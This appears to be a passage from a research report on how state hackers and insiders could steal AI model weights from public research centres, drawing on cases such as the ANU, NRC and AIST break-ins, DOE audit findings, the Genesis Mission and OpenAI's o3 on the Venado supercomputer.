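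Storing the data would have been at least as difficult. Vx-underground estimated that 10 petabytes would cost about $43,000 a month in the cheapest kind of rented storage. Hijacked computers would be free, but 1,000 of them would each have to hold 10 terabytes. Even with 10,000, each would have to hold a terabyte, the capacity of a good laptop's whole drive, and the owners would probably notice. Hofer saw a screenshot of the botnet's storage that showed about the right amount of data, but this is weak evidence because screenshots are easy to fake. The claimed size of 10 petabytes is the least believable part of the story, though these figures don't make it impossible.

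### If only a small part is true

Stealing a model would require copying far less data than was allegedly taken. A trillion-parameter model of 2 terabytes is one five-thousandth of the claimed volume, and copying it at the claimed rate would have taken 52 minutes. The table shows how far the claimed volume could be overstated and still be large enough to hold such a model.

| Share of the claim that is true | Data copied | Average rate over 180 days | Equivalent in 2-terabyte models |
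|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 10 petabytes | 5.1 gigabits per second | 5,000 |
| 1 percent | 100 terabytes | 51 megabits per second | 50 |
| 0.02 percent | 2 terabytes | 1 megabit per second | 1 |
| Only the samples | A few gigabytes | Negligible | None, though a model with one or two billion parameters would fit |

Even if the intruder exaggerated the amount stolen a hundredfold, they could still have taken every version of a large national model, including its checkpoints. The lowest transfer rate in the range, 1 megabit per second, is less than an ordinary video call uses.

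A centre could therefore have adequate defences against bulk theft and still lose a model. If it raised an alarm only when more than a terabyte went to one outside address in a day, a thief could send the 2-terabyte model at 300 gigabytes a day and finish within a week without triggering it. A hard cap of 1 megabit per second on outgoing traffic would prevent such a quick theft, but few research centres could accept that cap for the whole machine, so the weights would need a separate store with its own limit.

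It is harder to establish whether the intruder could open every customer's files. Fliegerfaust points out that screenshots and manuals may show that someone reached an internal system, but not that they could read everything on it. If the samples did come from several customers' private directories, the centre had failed to keep customers' files separate, and a model stored there would have been exposed as well. Whether the centre kept those files separate matters more for weight security than whether the alleged theft totalled 10 petabytes or 10 terabytes.

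No AI model is known to be among the material. The reviews by Hofer and SpyCloud mention none, and FlamingChina advertised aerospace, military, bioinformatics and fusion research. But Hofer did not go through every file. The centre also sells AI services and supports PyTorch, a standard program for training models, so some of its customers may well have kept weights there.

Model weights would also have been easier to exploit than the data on offer, because a buyer would not need analysts or months of sorting to use them. Hofer thought probably only state intelligence services could sort through 10 petabytes of engineering files and find something useful. Cary suspected many of the governments interested in the data already had it.

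### China's accusations against the NSA

Chinese officials have accused the US National Security Agency (NSA) of attacking two public research bodies in Xi'an. The first is Northwestern Polytechnical University, which specialises in aerospace and marine engineering. In the summer of 2022, its students and staff reported emails carrying data-stealing software, with subjects such as "research" and "assessment". In September, China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center blamed the NSA's hacking unit, the Office of Tailored Access Operations. According to Times Higher Education, the center alleged that the unit had used more than 40 hacking tools linked to the NSA and dozens of intermediary servers.

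The same report accused the NSA of tens of thousands of attacks on Chinese targets. Hong Kong Free Press (2022) noted that China had rarely disclosed specific attacks before. How much data the university lost is unclear. Chinese officials spoke of large amounts of sensitive data, but the university had said earlier that the emails caused no massive leak. The two statements may refer to different parts of a longer operation.

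The second target is the National Time Service Center, a research institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences that keeps the country's standard time. On October 19, 2025, the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, said that the NSA had been attacking the center since March 2022. The attackers allegedly began by exploiting a flaw in a foreign phone brand's messaging service to steal data from employees' phones. According to TechInformed, the ministry also reported stolen login credentials, attacks on the internal network, and attempts in 2023 and 2024 to enter a ground-based timing system. The ministry claimed to have foiled the attack (The Hacker News, 2025), though by its own account the attackers had already stolen some data.

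The ministry's post offered no evidence (Associated Press in Fortune, 2025). China's national computer emergency team did publish technical details, including names of malicious programs, a timeline and internet addresses. *NSA‑Backed Attack on China's Time‑keeping Center*, from Efficient Ops, summarised them. Such details can help other investigators look for the same intruder but do not establish who it was. Resemblance to known NSA tools is weaker evidence than it once was, because an anonymous group published many of those tools in 2016 and 2017 and anyone could have reused them. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, observed that neither China's allies nor private security companies had backed the accusation.

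The United States has not directly denied the accusation about the time centre. An NSA official told The Record that the agency does not confirm or deny media allegations about its operations. The US embassy in Beijing declined to address the details and called China the most active and persistent cyber threat to American networks. In August 2026, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman complained that Washington had never responded on the matter. The accusations are plausible, since breaking into foreign institutions of military interest is part of the NSA's work, but the public evidence does not prove them.

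A newer allegation concerns AI developers. *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes an unnamed security expert on NightEagle, a hacking group that the expert says operates from the United States. The group allegedly targets leading Chinese companies and institutions in semiconductors, quantum technology and large language models, and stepped up its attacks as China's AI industry grew. Feng names no victims, but the description would fit Peng Cheng Laboratory, the state laboratory in Shenzhen that builds the Pengcheng models. The only theft the article describes in detail is of emails, which the group allegedly took from important accounts at one organisation for nearly a year. Researchers' emails can reveal unpublished training methods, and an intruder can collect them without access to the supercomputer that holds the weights.

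## The US Department of Energy's national laboratories

The US Department of Energy oversees 17 national laboratories. Three of them, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, look after the country's nuclear weapons and belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the department. Most of the others work mainly on unclassified science, such as particle physics, materials and energy. Contractors run nearly all 17 for the government. Like the supercomputing centre in Tianjin, the laboratories serve both weapons designers and ordinary scientists, but they keep classified weapons work on separate networks.

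The laboratories build AI models and host models that companies have built. A thief who broke in might therefore find weights that belong to the government or to a company such as OpenAI, or a company's model that a laboratory has adapted with its own data.

### Models built under the Genesis Mission

On November 24, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the order's text in the Federal Register, directs the Secretary of Energy to set up a platform where researchers can train models on scientific data the government has collected over decades. It also calls for AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, to test hypotheses and automate experiments. Zhang (2025) reported in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* that within three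 weeks the department had announced $320 million for AI projects, mostly at the laboratories. Argonne National Laboratory received $30 million of it.

The laboratories tune reasoning models from US companies by training them further for the Department of Energy's own work, according to the department's April 2026 fact sheet, *Genesis Mission Models Team*. They also train specialised models on simulations and experimental results in chemistry, physics, biology and other fields. The largest of these may have a trillion parameters, according to a companion sheet, *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team*.

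The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains in *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* that the laboratories' supercomputers simulate nuclear reactions, weapons effects and the decay of materials on a scale that nobody else can match. These simulations produce data that no company could collect from the internet. A model trained on that data might have abilities that a thief could not get by downloading an open-weight model, though many of the laboratories' specialised models will interest only a few experts.

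The models team lists every model and agent in one searchable catalogue so that laboratories can find and reuse each other's work. An intruder could also use it to learn which models exist and which are worth stealing. The catalogue need not contain the weight files, and storing them separately would be a sensible precaution.

### What the platform connects

The platform, officially named the American Science and Security Platform, connects the laboratories' supercomputers to commercial cloud services, scientific datasets, AI models, experimental facilities and production plants. Its designers want it to run hundreds of agents at once and to work in open, restricted and classified settings.

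Outside researchers gain access mainly through the American Science Cloud, which links models, data and computing across the laboratories. GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (summer 2026) reports that the first round of funding gave 342 organisations access to it, including universities and companies. By then more than 15 government agencies had joined the Genesis Mission. The department and its laboratories led 87 of the projects, and other agencies, universities and companies led the rest.

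Participation has grown since. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reported 297 projects in the first year. MIT, Harvard and Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a fusion power developer, are among the leaders of the newest projects. A separate body, the Genesis Mission Consortium, brings companies, universities and charities together with the department. It grew from about 40 members in July 2026 to about 70 in November, Wilkinson (2026) reported in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*.

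An organisation with access to the cloud, such as a university, may be able to query a model without being able to copy its weights. Weight security depends more on which partners may download which models than on the total of 342, but the department's fact sheets do not specify these permissions.

The executive order requires the Secretary to vet outsiders who use the mission's "datasets, models, and computing environments" and to set uniform cybersecurity standards for them, but it has no separate rules for weights and no equivalent of RAND's security levels. The Secretary also had to plan how to bring in outside datasets with suitable protection. That plan was due by late March 2026, according to FedScoop's *Energy official says agency will deliver Genesis Mission goals*.

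Security also has to compete for money. Darío Gil, the Genesis Mission's director, told Wilkinson in November that funding limited the mission's scale. Both houses of Congress had rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft proposed at most about $468 million for Genesis work. Companies have pledged $2.5 billion, including $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits that 11 of them promised in October. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that Nvidia accounted for $1 billion. Computing credits help researchers use more AI, but laboratories can't use them to pay security staff.

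### OpenAI's o3 on Venado

In the best-known case of a laboratory hosting a company's model, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August 2025 that its Venado supercomputer was running o3, OpenAI's latest reasoning model at the time. Venado has 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips and was then the 19th-fastest supercomputer in the world. It spent its first year on research into materials, disease and the electricity grid. Earlier in 2025, Los Alamos had moved it to a classified network, where researchers from all three NNSA laboratories use it for work such as studying how plutonium ages.

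A company normally keeps its weights on its own servers and lets customers send questions over the internet. That is impossible on a network cut off from the internet, so OpenAI had to install the model directly on Venado. A government laboratory therefore holds a copy of a commercial model's weights, and OpenAI depends on the laboratory to guard that copy.

The Albuquerque Journal reported that, under the agreement, up to 15,000 scientists associated with the national laboratories were to have access to Venado and OpenAI's models. These scientists would use the models, but most of them should have no way to open the file containing the weights. The people who could copy that file are Venado's administrators and anyone who gained the same rights. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to weights to a few dozen people at most.

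In 2020, someone at Bath exploited a flaw to turn an ordinary supercomputer account into an administrator's. A user of Venado might find a similar flaw, but would first need a security clearance and would then have to get the weights off a network with no internet connection. That would probably mean carrying out a storage device, or tampering with equipment or software before it reached the laboratory. Both are possible, and CSIS cautions that isolated networks are not immune to attack. But both are slower and riskier than the thefts at Europe's academic centres, which the intruders carried out remotely.

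Classified systems are also becoming more connected to one another. In June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud service, built with Amazon, for information up to Secret/Restricted Data. Restricted Data is the legal category for nuclear weapons information. The service is the first cloud with department-wide approval for such material, and it will host NNSA's first Genesis work. It is meant to let widely separated laboratories and factories share tools and computing.

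This is hard to reconcile with the draft SL5 standard, which would confine each weight enclave to a single physical site. NNSA says its cloud keeps boundaries between users. If those boundaries failed, someone with access at one site might reach another site's models.

### The unclassified side

Much of the laboratories' AI work takes place outside classified networks. CSIS lists systems for training models, computing clusters for scientific simulations, storage areas where staff prepare data, and cloud tools for working with partners. These systems often run in less restricted environments because scientists need to exchange data with universities and companies whose staff have no clearance.

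The best public evidence about the department's unclassified cybersecurity comes from its Office of Inspector General, an internal watchdog that must evaluate it every year. For fiscal 2024, the office and its contractor, the accounting firm KPMG, tested systems at 29 department locations and published the results in *The Department of Energy's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2025).

The department had carried out 19 of the 63 recommendations left from earlier years, leaving 44 open. The inspectors added 79 new ones, and the department closed three of those before the year ended, so 120 were outstanding. The department closed 77 percent of old recommendations in fiscal 2021, 38 percent in 2022, 62 percent in 2023 and 30 percent in 2024. These counts are a rough measure, since one recommendation may concern a missing document and another a flaw that could let an intruder into the network.

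Nine locations had devices with unsupported software or missing security updates. At one of them, inspectors found more than 120 serious flaws on 58 of 62 workstations. At another, they found 660 flaws on servers, up from the 510 they had reported a year earlier. One site had file shares that let anyone on the network open folders of sensitive information without logging in.

KPMG also rated six of the locations on a five-level scale, where the fourth level counts as effective. Several of the ratings cover defences relevant to weight theft.

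| Defence | Sites rated effective, out of six |
|---|---|
| Login that resists phishing, for administrators | 5 |
| Login that resists phishing, for other users | 4 |
| Encryption and similar protection of sensitive data | 2 |
| Screening of staff before they get access | 1 |
| Detection and analysis of incidents | 1 |
| Control of administrator accounts | 0 |
| Prevention of data exfiltration | 0 |

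The sites did well on login security, the main weakness at Europe's supercomputers in 2020, but worst on defences against intruders already inside. Someone who gained administrator rights at one of these sites would have had a fair chance of copying large files without anyone stopping the transfer.

A site rated below effective could still have some defences. Three of the six had reached the third step on exfiltration, so they applied their policies consistently but did not adequately measure whether the policies worked. The inspectors chose what to test by judgement and warn that the results may not represent the whole department. They also withheld the sites' names, and the locations tested could include headquarters offices and clean-up sites as well as laboratories, so outsiders cannot tell from these figures how well Argonne or Oak Ridge protects a model.

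Less is public about the following year. In *Weaknesses Identified With the Department of Energy's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program in Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the Inspector General's office reported 33 findings, 13 of them repeats from earlier years. It made 73 recommendations, and managers at two locations disputed nine of them. The office kept the rest of the document confidential, including whether the department had fixed the older problems. The repeats suggest some sites still had weaknesses they had known about for at least a year.

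### Who is in charge of security

Part of the explanation is how the department works. More than 90 percent of its funding goes to contractors. For instance, a company called Triad National Security runs Los Alamos. The Inspector General's office wrote in *Management Challenges at the Department of Energy* (December 2025) that the department has no central structure for overseeing cybersecurity risks or collecting and comparing live data about attacks. Some sites follow the local federal office that supervises them but not the department's chief information officer. Others have resisted headquarters' requirements as "unfunded mandates".

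Contractors therefore keep using outdated security rules. In the fiscal 2024 evaluation, inspectors found that 82 of 101 systems at four sites still used a version of the federal security controls that NIST had withdrawn in 2021. Officials at those sites blamed limited resources and other priorities.

A lack of central oversight makes it easier for an intruder to move between laboratories unnoticed. In the 2020 attack, each European centre saw only its own part until someone passed on a warning. The department has begun to address this with a new office that gathers security data from its sites, and with dashboards to display it. But it lost more than 3,500 of its 15,705 federal employees in 2025. That figure excludes contractors' staff, so the loss affects the people who supervise the laboratories more than those who run their networks.

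The same report called on the department to establish a comprehensive framework for governing AI. A few weeks after the Genesis Mission began, officials were still writing an AI strategy to cover security and risk management. Starting the mission before finishing the strategy is a concern because it is harder to impose common rules on laboratories and partners that have already built their systems.

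KPMG then audited the department's governance of cybersecurity and information technology. The Inspector General's office released only a summary of the audit, *The Department of Energy’s Cybersecurity and Information Technology Governance Program* (2026), in May. The auditors identified eight areas for improvement and made 11 recommendations, all of which the department accepted. They found outdated contracts and policies, including the standard terms for contractors and subcontractors. The department also lacked a complete risk-monitoring programme and a full inventory of its information systems.

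The inventory matters for securing model weights because checkpoints and tuned versions multiply quickly, and an owner who does not know which systems exist cannot know where all the copies are. Individual laboratories may keep better records than headquarters. In the fiscal 2024 ratings, four of the six sites had an effective inventory of their own systems. The Genesis repository could also help if researchers register working copies of their models as well as finished ones.

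### The SharePoint intrusion of July 2025

In July 2025, hackers exploited a previously unknown flaw in Microsoft SharePoint, software for storing and sharing documents. Microsoft linked the wider wave of attacks, which hit hundreds of organisations, to groups based in China. The Department of Energy said the attacks began to affect it, including the NNSA, on July 18. It described the effect as minimal and said it was restoring the very small number of systems that the intruders had reached.

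The department attributed the limited damage partly to its widespread use of Microsoft's cloud. This is plausible, because the flaw existed only in copies of SharePoint that organisations ran on their own servers. However, the department measured the intrusion by the number of systems affected, which is a poor guide to the loss because a single document server can hold a whole division's papers. Such a server would not normally store model weights, but it might well hold network plans, staff lists or notes on unpublished training methods, all of which would help someone trying to steal the weights.

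Microsoft had no complete fix when the attacks began, so even a fully updated site could have lost data in the first days. A site can limit the damage in such a case by noticing the intruder and stopping files from leaving, but those were among the weakest defences at the six sites KPMG rated.

### Commercial spying and nuclear secrets

CSIS published its analysis before the Genesis Mission began, when the American Science Cloud was still a proposal. CSIS argues that partnerships between AI companies and the laboratories make an attack more attractive in some ways and less attractive in others.

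One effect is deterrence. A state that breaks into an AI company to steal a model can expect a mild response, or none if nobody can prove who did it. If the same model is kept near nuclear weapons work, the US government might treat the break-in as a far more serious provocation, which makes stealing it riskier for the attacker.

Every new partner or cloud connection also gives attackers another possible way in, and as the laboratories strengthen their own systems, attackers have more reason to target the weaker organisations around them. CSIS gives the example of Silk Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China, which used stolen access keys and cloud accounts to collect data from valuable targets. A group like that could steal what a partner company holds without accessing an NNSA network.

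The two effects work in opposite directions, and the second looks stronger for most Genesis work. Deterrence depends on the attacker believing that the United States would treat the theft as an attack on its nuclear programme. That is believable for a break-in at Los Alamos, but much less so for one at a university that designs enzymes using the American Science Cloud. The SharePoint attacks provide modest evidence about deterrence. The hackers reached systems of the NNSA itself, and no retaliation of the kind CSIS envisages is publicly known. But the same campaign hit many other organisations, so the US government had little reason to see it as an operation against nuclear weapons.

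CSIS's other concern is that thieves who want only a commercial model may enter a network that also supports nuclear research. Defenders could mistake their search through the files for preparation for an attack on the weapons programme, and the government might retaliate. Deterrence depends on the same uncertainty about an intruder's aims. An intrusion that looks more alarming is more likely to discourage a careful attacker, but it also has worse consequences if a careless one goes ahead.

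Keeping company models and nuclear-related work on clearly separate systems would reduce this risk, but it would also remove some of the deterrence. CSIS recommends more limited measures, including strict approval and identity checks for members of the Science Cloud and keeping the most sensitive data inside the laboratories. It also wants the US government to designate leading AI companies as critical infrastructure, which would entitle them to more federal intelligence about threats and faster help after an attack.

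### Experience with secrets

One could reply to these worries that the laboratories have guarded nuclear secrets since the 1940s. They already have isolated networks, guarded buildings and staff with government clearances. An AI company would have to spend years building much of this to meet the draft SL5 standard.

The argument is convincing for Venado, because the copy of o3 at Los Alamos is very probably harder to steal than the copies on the commercial servers OpenAI uses to serve customers. Hosting o3 there adds little risk, but it does not make the other copies safer, since a thief can choose which copy to target.

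The argument is weaker for the rest of the laboratories' AI work. Their long experience is mainly with classified information, and the weights of a model trained on unclassified data are not ordinarily classified. Only three of the 17 laboratories belong to the NNSA. Inspectors also found basic faults on the department's unclassified networks, such as missing updates and default passwords, so its skill in protecting classified networks has evidently not spread to all the others.

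Weapons designs and AI models also differ in how many people need to use them. A laboratory can keep a warhead design in a few rooms and show it only to a few cleared specialists. A scientific model is worth its cost only if many researchers can use it, and the Genesis platform's designers expect it to process trillions of tokens per minute. The department could move its most valuable models to the classified side, where they would be much safer, but most of the researchers at its partner universities and companies would then be unable to use them.

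## State-sponsored break-ins at public research institutes

Most public research institutes have no classified network where they could move a valuable model, so they depend on ordinary office and university networks. A few have explained in detail how intruders got in. The fullest account is a report the Australian National University (ANU) published in October 2019 about a break-in that had begun eleven months earlier.

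### The intrusion at the Australian National University

On November 9, 2018, the intruders emailed a senior staff member, who only previewed the message without clicking a link or opening an attachment. Its code still sent the staff member's login details to outside web addresses, according to iTnews' *ANU hackers built 'shadow ecosystem' to stay hidden for six weeks*. The security company SentinelOne pointed out that training staff not to click would not have helped.

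Three days later, the intruders entered a web server belonging to one of the university's schools, apparently with stolen credentials, according to *ANU outlines "shockingly sophisticated" cyber attack* (Bushell-Embling, 2019). From there they reached an old server that hosted trial software. ANU planned to retire this server within about a year, but it still had wide access to the rest of the network. Investigators suspect the intruders exploited a flaw to take full control of it. The intruders used this "attack station", as ANU called it, to collect passwords from network traffic, map the network and break into other computers.

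The intruders were looking for the part of ANU's network that held personnel, finance and student records. Readily available tools failed to get them into it, so they assembled their own program inside the network. Investigators never recovered the program, but they think the intruders very probably used it, along with password cracking, to get into the databases. The intruders then used a commercial tool to extract records directly from the databases. This bypassed the university's application logs, according to *ANU incident report on massive data breach is a must-read* (2019), a ZDNet article. They sent stolen data out by email and through other compromised machines.

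A routine firewall change in November cut the intruders off from the attack station before they had erased their traces. It took them about two weeks to get back in and set up a second station. They then emailed 40 staff who had privileged accounts and obtained a handful of passwords. ANU's IT staff found the second station and shut it down, but treated it as an isolated event. The intruders apparently tried again in February 2019 and failed.

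The Australian National University estimates that the intruders spent about six weeks in its network, mostly before mid-December 2018. Staff first saw signs of them in April 2019, during a planned search for intruders. On May 17, 189 days after the intruders' first email, staff established that the intruders had breached the records system.

ANU first feared it had lost 19 years of records. It later put the loss at about 700 megabytes, or 0.035 percent of the databases, according to Millhouse in *Report Reveals Data Breach was “a Diamond Heist”*. Those figures imply that the intruders reached databases holding about 2 terabytes, as much as the weights of a trillion-parameter model. The 700-megabyte estimate is uncertain because ANU had incomplete records of the transfers and could not tell which files were taken.

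The investigators found no sign that the intruders had looked at research data, although they could have reached it. The investigators told The Canberra Times that such access would have left traces, as it did in the personnel database. This is plausible but not certain, since the intruders routinely wiped logs and disks, and most of the surviving evidence came from the machine they had lost by accident.

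ANU admitted that it did not have a full list of its old devices, that its firewalls did not cover every part of its public network, and that it had not finished introducing two-factor login. RAND expects multifactor login even at SL1. ANU had started to improve its security after a separate break-in earlier in 2018, but said it had too little time to finish before the second one. It then planned to rebuild its network over four years.

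The Australian National University (ANU) declined to say who was responsible. *Lessons from the ANU cyberattack*, a commentary in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's The Strategist, argues that the intruder was probably connected to a state, because nobody appeared to have sold the data and personal details of future officials would be useful to a foreign intelligence agency. ANU estimated that five to fifteen people had worked around the clock, which also suggests a well-funded operation. But state involvement is an inference from motive and skill, and no government has publicly confirmed it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of Australian National University* lists China as the suspected sponsor of the earlier 2018 break-in, but ANU's investigators found that the two intruders behaved differently.

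### Canada's National Research Council and Japan's AIST

In July 2014, Canada's government blamed "a highly sophisticated Chinese state-sponsored actor" for a break-in at the National Research Council (NRC), the country's main public research organisation (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, 2014). The Communications Security Establishment (CSE), Canada's electronic intelligence agency, had detected the intrusion. China denied involvement.

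AIST, a Japanese public institute with about 2,300 researchers, could not identify the country behind its break-in. According to AIST's *産総研の情報システムに対する不正なアクセスに関する報告* (2018), investigators traced the connections to 155 foreign internet addresses and one Japanese university. The intruders worked from Monday to Friday, between about 4:30 p.m. and 2 a.m. Japanese time. Those hours fit an office day in western Europe or a late shift in East Asia, so they do little to identify the culprit.

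| Institute | Attribution | Way in | Time to detection | What was taken | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANU, Australia (2018) | None by the university | Email that worked when previewed | 189 days | About 700 megabytes, apparently staff and student records | Four-year network rebuild planned |
| NRC, Canada (2014) | Chinese state-sponsored actor, according to the Canadian government | Emailed links to compromised websites | Not in the government's 2014 statement | Not established in the first official analysis | Rebuild expected to take about a year; internal estimate of hundreds of millions of dollars |
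| AIST, Japan (2017–18) | None | Guessed passwords | 102 days | Emails from up to 143 accounts and 120 items of unpublished research, either copied or viewed | Nearly seven weeks without a full internet connection |

At the NRC, the emailed links led staff to websites that installed malware through an outdated version of Internet Explorer. The malware helped the intruders steal passwords, according to Bronskill's *China-based hackers installed malware on NRC computers, report claims*. A federal analysis concluded that the intruders were apparently after intellectual property and trade secrets but did not establish what they took. The NRC's president warned that any information in its systems might have been compromised, VentureBeat reported.

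The cost figure in the table is an estimate of the potential cost, not a total of bills paid. It comes from a government slide described in IT World Canada's *NRC hack cost Ottawa ‘hundreds of millions,’ Globe reports*. IT World Canada also reported that the NRC expected the new systems to take about a year. Malone (2026) reports in *Internal briefing says Canada's National Research Council remains exposed to high-risk cyber attacks* that the rebuild after two major attacks was troubled, and that an internal briefing warned the NRC was still exposed to high-risk attacks.

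AIST's report is useful to other research institutes because it traces the break-in from one system to the next. When AIST moved its email to a cloud service, it stopped requiring staff to connect through a VPN, so outsiders could log in with just a username and password. The intruders obtained every employee's username and tried likely passwords. By the end of December 2017 they had entered 100 accounts, most of which used simple keyboard patterns as passwords. A contractor noticed the password guessing and twice reported that every attempt had failed.

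The intruders also tried AIST's VPN but could not get in because it required a code from a separate device. One of AIST's research centres had set up a software development website on a rented outside server, and anyone controlling the site could operate machines inside AIST's network. The intruders took over the site on December 15. They later used a server that monitored electricity use to enter the network that administrators used to manage AIST's systems. AIST thinks they found the server's password in an employee's email. They could also read network equipment passwords stored unencrypted on a contractor's server.

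On February 6, 2018, an administrator at AIST happened to notice a login to their email account from a university they did not normally connect from. The intruders remained active for four more days and deleted traces on one server. AIST found that none of the exposed material belonged to its highest secrecy class and judged that outsiders could make little use of the unpublished research. These are AIST's own conclusions, although outside experts reviewed its report.

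AIST's organisation was part of the problem. About 50 research departments handled much of their own security, often through researchers without specialist training. About 40 contractors, which AIST had chosen by lowest price, ran most of the central systems. A consortium that builds a language model across many universities could have similar trouble making every member follow the same rules.

Under a cap of 1 megabit per second on outgoing traffic, copying a trillion-parameter model would take about 185 days. AIST's staff would have found the intruders before the transfer finished, but ANU's would have found them four days after it finished if the copying had begun with the first email and never stopped. The cap would not have prevented the theft of a 70-billion-parameter model at either institute, because copying one would take only 13 days. ANU's intruders could have copied such a model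 three times in the six weeks they spent inside.

### Attacks aimed at AI researchers

None of these intruders is known to have been looking for AI models. There is more direct evidence of interest in AI from the security company Proofpoint, which said in 2024 that a phishing campaign (deceptive emails) was aimed at US AI experts. The allegation that NightEagle targets Chinese AI developers is weaker evidence because its source is an unnamed expert.

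Access to an AI researcher's mailbox can help an intruder get closer to stealing model weights, though many steps remain after the initial phishing. At ANU, the intruders used a senior employee's calendar to plan later phishing emails. AIST believes its intruders used employees' emails to locate its file-sharing system and find the server password. Most of the 43 accounts they entered in early 2018 belonged to IT staff, probably because they wanted to learn more about the network. At a national developer, the same kind of search could reveal where the checkpoints are and who can open them.

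### How often states attack

Canada's Communications Security Establishment detected an average of more than 2,500 state-sponsored activities a year against Canadian government networks between 2013 and 2015, according to a government evaluation described in IT World Canada's *Canadian government suffers dozens of successful state-sponsored cyber attacks*. More than 6 percent of them breached government systems, which would be about 150 breaches a year if that share held throughout the period, though the evaluation found that breaches were becoming less frequent.

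These figures are more than ten years old and group research bodies with tax offices and ministries. They may also not fully cover the NRC's network, which was outside the main government network in 2014. Dividing the number of breaches by the number of departments would not give the risk to a research institute.

The number of known attacks also depends on how closely defenders monitor their networks. The National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians' *Evolution of the Government's Framework for Cyber Defence* reports that CSE gained permission in 2008 to expand its monitoring and placed sensors on a network that carried internet traffic for more than 70 departments. CSE then discovered that China had compromised several of these departments and stolen large amounts of data.

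Universities may have less of this protection. Canada's defence minister has made them eligible for help from the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), but they have to request it and CSE can refuse, according to the National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians' *Key Cyber Defence Players, Authorities and Activities*. By May 2021, CSE had placed its defensive sensors at only one organisation outside the federal government, a company that was already under attack.

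### Why the cases do not give a yearly probability

The known break-ins are not enough to reliably estimate how likely a national AI lab is to suffer one in a given year. The result would depend almost entirely on guesses about how many institutes are comparable to the three in the table and what share of break-ins they discover and disclose. If 100 institutes are comparable, three break-ins between 2014 and 2018 would mean a risk of 0.6 percent per institute per year. If institutes also discovered and disclosed only one break-in in ten, the risk would be 6 percent. With the same disclosure rate but only 30 comparable institutes, it would be 20 percent.

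Adding later cases, such as the break-ins at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute in 2021 and Japan's space agency JAXA from 2023, would not solve this, because those were also found and made public. The intruders apparently wanted personnel records at ANU and trade secrets at the NRC. A lab with a valuable unreleased model might attract more effort, and one that publishes its weights might attract less. None of these break-ins is known to have yielded model weights, but the three in the table happened before large language models became a likely target.

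The evidence supports the more limited claim that capable states can get into the ordinary networks of public research institutes. The NRC break-in, which was officially attributed to a state, is one example. The AIST break-in supports the claim indirectly even if no state was involved, because AIST's investigators estimated that one person or a few people had carried it out, and a state could easily assemble a team of that size.

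CSE's tests provide stronger evidence because they do not depend on a victim noticing an intruder. From 2002 to 2012, the agency used unclassified methods to try to break into the networks of government departments that had agreed to be tested. It always succeeded, according to the parliamentary committee, and eventually stopped because the tests had become less useful. The tests covered Canadian departments, and defences have improved since, but it would be optimistic to assume that a typical university today is better protected than the defence ministry and federal police were then.

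An intruder who gets into a lab's network may still be unable to reach the weights. AIST's VPN blocked the intruders because it required a second credential, and they got in only through another route that a research centre had left open. A national lab should therefore assume that a state can enter its office network, and keep unreleased weights on a separate system that cannot be accessed with staff passwords or from office computers.

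## Insiders and staff vetting at Japan's AIST and the US laboratories

Storing unreleased weights separately can keep out an intruder with a stolen staff password, but any staff member with access could still copy the files or help an outsider do so. Two cases of insiders taking research are well documented publicly, one at AIST, the Japanese institute whose network outsiders had entered in 2017, and one at Google. Neither man took model weights, and the AIST data were about chemistry, not AI. The AIST case is still relevant because the institute runs ABCI 3.0, a public supercomputer built for AI.

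### The AIST researcher

On June 15, 2023, Tokyo police arrested Quan Hengdao, a Chinese national and senior researcher who had worked at AIST since 2002. The Tokyo District Court convicted him in February 2025 of disclosing a trade secret. The file he sent described how to make a fluorine compound that insulates electrical equipment and warms the climate less than the gas now in use. It listed three reaction steps and included tables of the temperatures, proportions and contact times that gave the best results. The closest equivalent in AI would be a training recipe, which records the settings that worked.

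Quan leaked the file fifteen minutes after receiving it. His assistant emailed it to him at 4:13 p.m. on April 13, 2018, and he saved it on his work computer in a folder named after a company in Beijing. At 4:27 he wrote to the company's office manager that the document was confidential and that only four people, himself included, could see it. A minute later he forwarded the file from his AIST address. The following week, the company applied for a Chinese patent that used the same method for the first step and named Quan as a co-inventor.

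Quan had founded the company, and his wife was its legal representative and main shareholder. AIST had hired the assistant to support Quan's research, but the assistant was also the company's head of research. The assistant and another researcher, whom Quan had recommended to AIST, ran the experiments in AIST's laboratories and on its instruments. Quan had no permission for this outside work.

AIST had the usual controls. Staff needed an identity card to enter the building, a password for the computer and sometimes a one-time code for email. These controls could not stop Quan because he was authorized to use all of them. He had also given his password to an administrative assistant and, he said, to the research assistant, so his lawyers could argue that somebody else had sent the email. The judges rejected this argument, partly because the message sent a minute earlier had his name on it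 and contained orders only he was in a position to give.

His lawyers also argued that AIST could not have kept the research secret, since it did not know the research existed. The judges answered that under AIST's rules, all results of staff research belong to the institute and are confidential from the start, even if unlabelled. A university consortium with vaguer rules on who owns a checkpoint or a training log might find such a case harder to win.

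The court sentenced Quan to two and a half years in prison, suspended for four years, and a fine of 2 million yen (about $13,000). The judges said he had planned the crime and betrayed a publicly funded institute, but gave him credit for a clean record and years of useful research.

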